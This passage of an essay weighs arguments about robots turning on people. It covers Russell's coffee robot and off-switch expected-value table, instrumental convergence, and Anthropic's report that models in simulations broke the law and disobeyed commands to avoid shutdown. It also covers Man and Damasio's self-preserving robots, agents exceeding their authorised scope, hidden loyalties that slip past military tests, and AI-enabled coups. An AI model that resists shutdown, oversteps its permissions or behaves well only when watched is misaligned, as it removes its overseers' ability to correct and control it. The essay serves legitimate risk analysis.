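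If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, charm would seldom be enough to get a robot near a weapon or a power station. People would have to certify the robot, insure it and train staff to work with it, and most of them would never meet it. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect more and more human jobs to consist of controlling AI. The people in all these roles would be gatekeepers, and a robot would have to get past many of them.

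The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues for layered defences across society, because trying to stop dangerous AI from spreading relies on a single chokepoint and is therefore fragile. The gatekeeper calculation supports this only if an attacker has to defeat several of the defences. A locked freezer, a disease surveillance system and a stock of vaccines each still help if the guard gives in. But if a hundred laboratories held the same virus, each with one guard, the attacker would need to persuade only one of the hundred guards.

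AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the prediction that advanced AI will spread slowly, and argues that people can't rely on controlling AI systems without also getting the systems' goals right. The AISI incident gives critics a good example. Agents in such tests were commonly given open internet access, and the institute admits that it did not reconsider the risk quickly enough as models improved. It now requires staff to justify such access each time. If an organisation devoted to AI safety could grant too much access by default, a busy warehouse might well do the same. However, the institute's security team noticed the unusual traffic and contained the incident within about an hour, which is the sort of resilience Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. They accept in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that institutions will have to react nimbly to effects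 nobody can foresee.

### Handing over authority willingly

All these defences assume that people want to keep control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that they might give it away without any AI system plotting to take it. According to the paper, economies and governments serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but also because they need human workers. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to paying for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy.

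If machines do the work more cheaply, firms that insist on close human supervision will lose business to firms that don't. Workers will lose their wages, and with them much of their influence as customers and strikers. A state funded by taxes from AI companies will have less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies can use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues think this could make humanity's loss of influence permanent.

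The power company shows how ordinary the decisions might be. Its manager lets robots approve each other's repairs because a rival has done so and cut its prices. She may not like or even trust the robots, but if she refuses, customers leave and the rival takes over her part of the grid. A refusal kept the door shut in the gatekeeper calculation, but here it passes the decision to someone else. After twenty years, there may be no human electricians left who could do the work again.

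People might remain comfortable during such a change, with money to spend but less and less say in the decisions that shape the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They also describe absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can no longer afford what they need to live. In their account, losing influence could lead to human extinction in this way, without the use of weapons.

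The argument is about incentives, and there is little direct evidence for its later stages. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If robots stayed unreliable at a few essential jobs, as Lee expects, workers would keep some of their bargaining power. Voters could also require every company by law to provide human supervision, so that no company lost business by doing so. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies and countries that stood to gain without such laws would put pressure on them, and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

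Gradual disempowerment makes step 5 of the susceptibility argument more plausible, because it identifies many ordinary decisions that affect human control. It also makes emotion less important, since a robot doesn't have to exploit anyone's feelings if managers have good commercial reasons to give it authority. Fondness for machines might weaken resistance, and Kulveit and colleagues include companionship among the things AI could provide in place of people. But competition could lead even people who dislike robots to give them authority.

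### Legal limits on manipulation

Some governments have begun to restrict emotional manipulation by AI. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in a similarly harmful way. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

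China's rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026, the South China Morning Post reports. A draft published in December 2025 would have banned emotional manipulation and required services to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

These rules can restrain companies, but not a robot that already disobeys its owner. They also leave large gaps. The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, and a warm conversational style like GPT-4o's would probably not count as manipulation under Article 5 unless regulators could connect it to a deliberate technique and a serious harm.

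Laws can also change how many people have to agree to a decision. Some AI systems identify people remotely, such as by their faces. Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies, at least two qualified people will usually have to confirm a match from such a system separately before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not cover a power company that lets robots approve each other's repairs.

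## Why a robot might turn on people, and whether missing emotion matters

The robot electrician's harmful aims have so far been only an assumption. A real robot could come to do harm in three ways. Its designers might give it a goal that leads to harm they didn't intend. An attacker might take control of it, which researchers have shown is possible with robots already on sale. Or its owner might order it to hurt people. In each case, a human in the robot's place might feel horror and stop, so the missing-restraint argument matters for all three.

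### A robot sent to fetch coffee

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that anyone using a machine that people cannot easily interrupt had "better be quite sure" that its purpose was the one they really wanted. The computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes him in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016) and gives the example of a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch coffee if somebody switches it off, so even without a built-in survival instinct, it has a reason to disable its off switch or kill anyone who might get in its way.

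Money would also help with the errand, because the robot could buy coffee if the kitchen had run out, and a second robot could take over if the first broke down. The robot would also have a reason to stop anyone from reprogramming it to make tea. The same advantages would help with most other errands. Bostrom uses the term *instrumental convergence* for the idea that machines with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, gaining resources and keeping their goals unchanged.

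A robot could have a reason to turn on its owner that is too weak to act on. If a robot with one adult's abilities locked its owner in the cellar, it would soon have to deal with the police, and it would be less likely to deliver the coffee than if it had simply gone to fetch it. The errand also ends when the coffee arrives. Instrumental convergence is more worrying for goals with no natural end, such as making a company as profitable as possible, and for machines that could expect to get away with resisting people. It therefore explains why Karnofsky's millions of copies might resist being switched off better than it explains why a single household robot would.

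Some experimental evidence supports the idea. Anthropic reported in 2025 that in simulated scenarios some AI models would break the law and disobey direct commands to avoid being shut down or replaced, even if a person would die as a result. The researchers designed the scenarios to leave the models few other ways of reaching their goals, so the results show that such behaviour is possible but not that it is common.

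### Would a robot need to want power?

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks these fears confuse intelligence with motivation. In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* (2018), he argues that intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and that the goal has to come from somewhere else. People often want to dominate their rivals because natural selection, which produced their intelligence, is a competition. A machine designed by engineers could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that willingly barbecue themselves for people to eat. Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes him as saying that the fear projects "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

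Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador make the same objection in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019). They write that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Female Asian elephants, for example, are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males fight each other for mates. According to The Decoder, LeCun later added that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss.

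This is a good answer to *R.U.R.*, in which the robots revolt like resentful slaves. But Russell also rejects the idea that machines might spontaneously become evil, calling it "just silly". His coffee robot has no drive to rule anyone and would disable its off switch only because being switched off could stop it from fetching the coffee. In 2026, AI agents acted outside their authorised scope on real systems, so machines can evidently exceed their instructions without an evolved drive to dominate.

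Both sides agree that intelligence does not give a machine its goals. Pinker finds this reassuring because designers can choose harmless goals, but Russell worries that a machine's intelligence would not correct a goal its designers had chosen badly.

Pinker separately argues that stories about badly chosen goals, such as a machine that floods a town to maintain the water level behind a dam, are self-refuting. In these stories, engineers can build a nearly all-powerful machine, yet they put it in charge without testing it. The machine is also brilliant but misunderstands a simple request, although working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence.

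The second point is persuasive about misunderstandings, since a robot as capable as an ordinary adult would know that nobody wanted the town flooded. But if thinking and wanting are distinct, as Pinker himself says, a robot could understand what its designers meant and still pursue whatever its training had rewarded, just as a con artist understands what his victims want and still cheats them. Testing would catch some of these faults, but only in situations that the testers thought of or could reproduce.

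A newer version of the objection is based on how AI systems have developed. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* compares them to domesticated animals, because designers, customers and regulators decide which systems survive and mostly prefer friendly, cooperative ones. GPT-5, for example, did not come from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild.

This pressure is real, but thousands of years of breeding have not stopped dogs from biting people. People can select only for what they notice, and a robot that was friendly only while somebody was watching would pass the same tests as one that was always friendly. People also don't always choose what is good for them. The companion apps that made users feel guilty about leaving kept them talking for longer.

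### Keeping a robot unsure of what people want

Russell's remedy is to give a robot the sole purpose of achieving what people value, rather than a fixed task. The robot would start out uncertain what people value and learn more by watching their choices. He argues that such a robot would benefit from leaving its off switch enabled, because a person who reached for the switch would give it information about what they wanted.

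An example shows why. Suppose the robot is considering throwing out an old coffee machine to make room for a better one. It estimates an 80 per cent chance that its owner would be pleased and gain 10 points, and a 20 per cent chance that the machine belonged to her grandmother, in which case the owner would lose 20 points. If the robot waits, the owner can switch it off before it does anything she would regret.

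| What the robot does | Expected value to the owner |
|---|---:|
| Disables the switch and throws the machine out | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Waits and lets her decide | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 |

More generally, if *U* is the value of an action to the owner and E means the average over what the robot thinks possible, then:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting for an owner who always chooses correctly, and the right side is the best the robot can do without her. Waiting is never worse, and it is better whenever the robot thinks she might choose differently than it would.

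Even if the owner made the wrong choice one time in ten, waiting would still be worth 6.8 points, more than the 4 points from acting alone. But if the robot became certain that she would be pleased, acting alone would be worth 10 points and waiting only 9, because she would sometimes make mistakes. The robot would then have a reason to disable the switch, so the method depends on the robot remaining uncertain, even after years of watching its owner.

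Russell accepts that people are inconsistent and weak-willed, that they disagree with each other, and that a robot should not copy the values of those who are "just plain evil". A robot would have to tell a bad choice from an unusual preference, which people find difficult too. He thinks companies will have strong commercial reasons to solve these problems, since one robot that cooked the family cat for dinner could ruin the whole industry. The method is attractive here mainly because it does not require the robot to feel anything.

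### Harm on someone's orders

A robot that did exactly what it was told would avoid the problem of the coffee errand, but it would be only as safe as the person giving the orders. LeCun and Zador concede that armies of robots might one day fight a world war. They add that the robots would "remain under our command", but that would not protect the people the robots were ordered to attack.

Pinker's shmoos are so obliging that they would barbecue themselves for their owner, but a creature that obedient might also be willing to kill other people for its owner. Asahara had to persuade trained chemists to make nerve gas. An owner of obedient robots with the same skills would not have to persuade anyone, and neither would a hijacker who got past the robots' security.

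Designers could reduce this danger by giving the robot goals that require it to refuse certain orders, whoever owns it. People usually refuse such orders partly because of how they feel about them, so it is unclear whether a machine without feelings could be relied on to do the same.

### Thierry's perfect psychopath

For years Thierry, the neuroscientist behind the best-known image for the missing-restraint argument, did not worry about AI because he thought of it as an adviser. In his article for Bangor University, he objects to giving it executive power, the ability to carry out its own decisions. Today's systems can tell a person how to build a conservatory. A later one might choose the builders and pay them from the owner's budget, and another might recover debts owed to a company with no limits on its methods.

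Such a system would have no emotion, which Thierry considers crucial to decisions. He argues that the best decision is not always the most rational one. If people asked a powerful AI with executive control to solve the climate crisis, it might begin by drastically reducing the human population, since humans cause the pollution. Human decision-makers would hopefully never choose this because they are averse to causing harm. Thierry says a system without that aversion would be "the perfect psychopath".

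The best evidence that emotion helps people decide comes from Damasio's patients, whose brain damage had dulled their feelings and who lost money in a card game. But playing cards is very different from planning a massacre. The patients' brains had also developed to work with feelings before the damage. A machine that had never relied on feelings might make good decisions in some other way, as a chess program does.

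The climate example has a different fault. The imaginary AI kills people because its goal covers pollution but not human lives. This is the coffee robot's problem on a larger scale, and including human lives in the goal would address it whether or not the machine had feelings.

#### Emotion as a cause of cruelty

Thierry also considers only the emotions that hold people back. In Rwanda in 1994, radio broadcasts stirred up hatred and fear of the Tutsi minority, and in about a hundred days soldiers, militias and ordinary neighbours killed at least half a million people. Revenge, humiliation and devotion to a leader have led to many other killings. A robot without emotions would lack these motives as well as pity. It is hard to say which absence would matter more, because we can't know how many massacres pity has prevented.

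#### Refusing without feeling

Companies train language models to refuse requests for help with weapons, and the models often do refuse, though there is no good evidence that they feel horror at the idea. A machine can therefore have some restraint without emotion. Jailbreaking can get round that restraint, but human conscience can fail too, as Milgram's obedience experiments showed.

#### What is wrong with a psychopath

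Lack of empathy is only part of what makes a psychopath dangerous. A violent psychopath also wants something, such as money, status or excitement, and is willing to hurt people to get it. People don't fear thermostats, which also lack empathy. Comparing a machine to a psychopath can therefore mean assuming it has human desires, which it may not have. This is the same objection that LeCun and Pinker raise.

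USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California, says that even human sociopaths fear what might happen to them, whereas an AI system has no fear of pain or death to inhibit it. This would be alarming in a machine that already had a reason to do harm, but instrumental convergence suggests that such a machine might still be cautious. If being switched off would make it fail at its task, it would have a reason to avoid anything likely to get it caught. That would restrain the machine much as fear of prison restrains a criminal, and would also stop working when the machine expected nobody to find out.

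The argument that a robot would lack emotional restraint is most convincing for mistakes that nobody foresaw. A human official asked to cut pollution doesn't need a rule against mass murder, because the idea would horrify her even if it seemed to follow from her instructions. Her feelings can warn her about outcomes her employer never thought to forbid. A machine would need some equivalent, which it might learn from the many things people have written about right and wrong. Knowing that it has no feelings doesn't tell us whether it would apply what it had learned in an unfamiliar emergency, so we would need experiments to find out.

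Thierry's practical advice to limit what any one system can do by itself still holds despite these objections. About 22,000 planes are normally in the air at once, and he thinks an AI controlling all air traffic could in theory kill millions of people. Limits would reduce this danger even if the system turned out to have the right emotions.

### Would feelings make a robot safer?

Several researchers have proposed giving robots something like emotions, including Scheutz, who suggested it in 2009 as an answer to the one-way bond. But a robot that felt affection and guilt towards its owner might still cheat other people. The night guard might be in more danger from a robot that sincerely loved an owner who wanted the virus.

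#### Robots with something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Damasio and his colleague Kingson Man argue that an intelligent machine should have "its own meta-goal of self-preservation", as living things do. Homeostasis is how a body keeps its temperature, chemistry and other conditions within survivable limits. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains how a robot might imitate it. Engineers would first build the robot's body from soft materials full of sensors, so that it could detect a cut in its skin. Its software would learn to connect such damage with what was happening around the robot, and to find its own ways to avoid or repair the damage. Man and Damasio regard these internal signals as the artificial equivalent of feelings.

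They recognise that a robot concerned only with itself could be dangerous, so they propose two rules, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy", and say that the robot's feelings must be linked to people's. If its owner's pain made the robot feel worse, it would have a selfish reason not to hurt her. The Science News reporter found this a bit optimistic and suggested that people might need protection from robots that protected themselves.

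The roboticist Josh Bongard, who studies how bodies shape intelligence, tells the magazine Farsight that AI without a body is the unsafe kind because it has no "skin in the game". He argues that a program that has only read about the world will reach wrong conclusions, and that a machine is dangerous if it doesn't realise it may be at risk. A body lets a machine push against things and learn from what happens when they push back.

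Bongard's point about learning is plausible for physical work. A robot that has dropped a few glasses may handle the next one more carefully. But his claim about risk assumes that the same things endanger robots and people, which is true of a fall downstairs but not of a virus. Having a lot to lose also doesn't always prevent harm, since burglars have a lot to lose and still break into houses. A robot may have less to lose, because its manufacturer could load a saved copy of its program into a new body.

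#### Pain and the appearance of pain

Minoru Asada's team in Japan has given a childlike robot called Affetto an artificial "pain nervous system" and hopes it could eventually help robots empathise with people. Mind Matters (2020) objects that programming a robot to mimic reactions is not the same as producing real ones, and that Affetto feels nothing however convincing it looks.

For safety, the pain signal's effect on the robot's behavior matters more than whether the robot really feels pain. A signal that made the robot stop squeezing someone's hand would be useful even if the robot felt nothing. If the signal only changed its facial expression, the robot would be no gentler, and people would have another reason to pity it. Scheutz's worry about one-way bonds would then apply more strongly, because the robot would appear to have feelings it lacked.

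#### Fear of damage and the off switch

Man and Damasio want a robot to care about its own survival, but Russell's first principle is that a robot should have "no innate desire to protect itself". Their proposals conflict most sharply over the off switch. A robot that valued its own survival would always have a reason to resist being switched off, even when it had no task, whereas the coffee robot has a reason only while it still has coffee to fetch.

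Linking the robot's feelings to other people's, as proposed, might not remove this reason. If the robot counted being switched off as the worst thing that could happen to it, it might accept a good deal of its owner's distress to prevent that. It could also reduce the distress it shared in ways nobody wanted, such as sedating her or avoiding people in pain, as humans sometimes do when others' suffering upsets them.

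Fear can also make armed people more dangerous. A frightened police officer may shoot a man who is reaching for his wallet, whereas a robot that did not mind being damaged could wait to see what he took out. But a robot built to protect itself might shoot as early as the officer.

Ali Hossaini, an engineering researcher at King's College London, regards self-maintaining machines as the main threat. In *Modelling the Threat from AI* (2025), he argues that a machine that could find its own energy and reproduce might spread like an invasive species without being intelligent. He points out that bacteria, which have no minds, kill more people than smart bombs do. He wants engineering standards to limit machines' ability to draw energy directly from their surroundings, and audits of energy use to detect machines that have started to do so.

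Most of his evidence comes from living things and from simple machines modelled on them, such as a small robot from 1998 that learned to avoid obstacles. None of these machines could build another. His warning is therefore speculative, but it identifies a risk that Man and Damasio would have to justify, because they propose deliberately giving machines the concern for survival whose absence reassures LeCun and Pinker.

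A robot that feared damage for its own sake would probably be more careful on the stairs, but also more dangerous to anyone who tried to turn it off. Designers could get much of the benefit without that danger by building a robot that detects damage, stops work and calls for repairs, much as a car warns that its engine is overheating, but has no preference about whether anyone ever switches it on again.

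### Soldiers who refuse to fire

Human feeling has sometimes been people's last protection against their own government's weapons. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the parliament building, which crowds had gathered to defend, and the coup collapsed within three days. In Beijing in 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, but his army went without him. The soldiers sent into the city killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands.

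Soldiers refuse such orders partly out of horror at killing unarmed people, but also because they care about the law and about ending up on the losing side. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson and colleagues, notes that coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. An officer who expects everyone else to refuse has a strong reason to refuse as well.

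The report also mentions civilians who refused an order. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy resigned instead, but the next official in line carried out the order. The refusals didn't save the prosecutor's job, but they alerted the public, and Nixon had to resign ten months later.

#### How obedient robots would remove the check

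Even dictators depend on other people to fight, govern and work for them. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could end this dependence, and describe how this might happen in a democracy. In their scenario, tension with a rival country leads the army to hurriedly replace soldiers with robots. The head of state, who is also commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey his orders. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't make clear which comes first. When he gives an illegal order, some of the robots carry it out.

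Strikes and civil disobedience might not help after someone has seized power, because machines could do the strikers' work. The new ruler could also replace the people who had helped him, and would then have no allies who could turn against him.

The report mostly concerns AI systems that surpass the best human experts, and some of its scenarios need them. In one, the head of an AI company has his systems build a secret loyalty to him into military robots, hidden well enough to pass the army's tests. In another, a small group hacks many military systems at once. But robots would not need unusual abilities to obey a single leader, since they would only have to do the job of the human soldiers they replaced. The whole army would not have to consist of robots either. Davidson and colleagues point out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces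 from intervening. A few battalions is a few thousand soldiers. Manufacturers already build more humanoids than that in a year, though today's machines could not do a soldier's job.

#### Training robots to refuse

If a machine can refuse to do harm without feeling anything, developers could train military robots to refuse illegal orders. Davidson and colleagues recommend this and want independent teams to test the robots in a wide range of situations before any army uses them. One problem is deciding which orders are illegal during a constitutional crisis, when the courts and the president may disagree. A leader could also use AI to find a justification that the robots would accept.

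Another problem is that copies of one program are likely to react alike. If each of a thousand soldiers had an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing to fire, about a hundred would refuse, and the others would see them do it. A thousand copies of the same program might all refuse, which would be better, or all fire. Whoever controlled the robots' software might also be able to remove their restraint with one update, while no ruler could change the consciences of a thousand soldiers overnight. A human army's restraint depends partly on what soldiers feel and partly on no one person controlling all of their feelings.

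Robots that could refuse orders would revive the earlier worry that people might be unable to stop them. A robot that disobeyed a general because it judged his order illegal might also disobey a justified order to stand down. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a remote off switch that works separately from the robot's own judgement. They also suggest that several companies supply the robots, so that one hidden fault or hidden loyalty could not affect them all.

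Some of their other suggestions would keep people in a position to refuse orders. Junior officers could each command a small group of robots, so a general who wanted to use a large force would need their cooperation. A more tentative proposal is that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens, and that only human soldiers should deal with an uprising at home.
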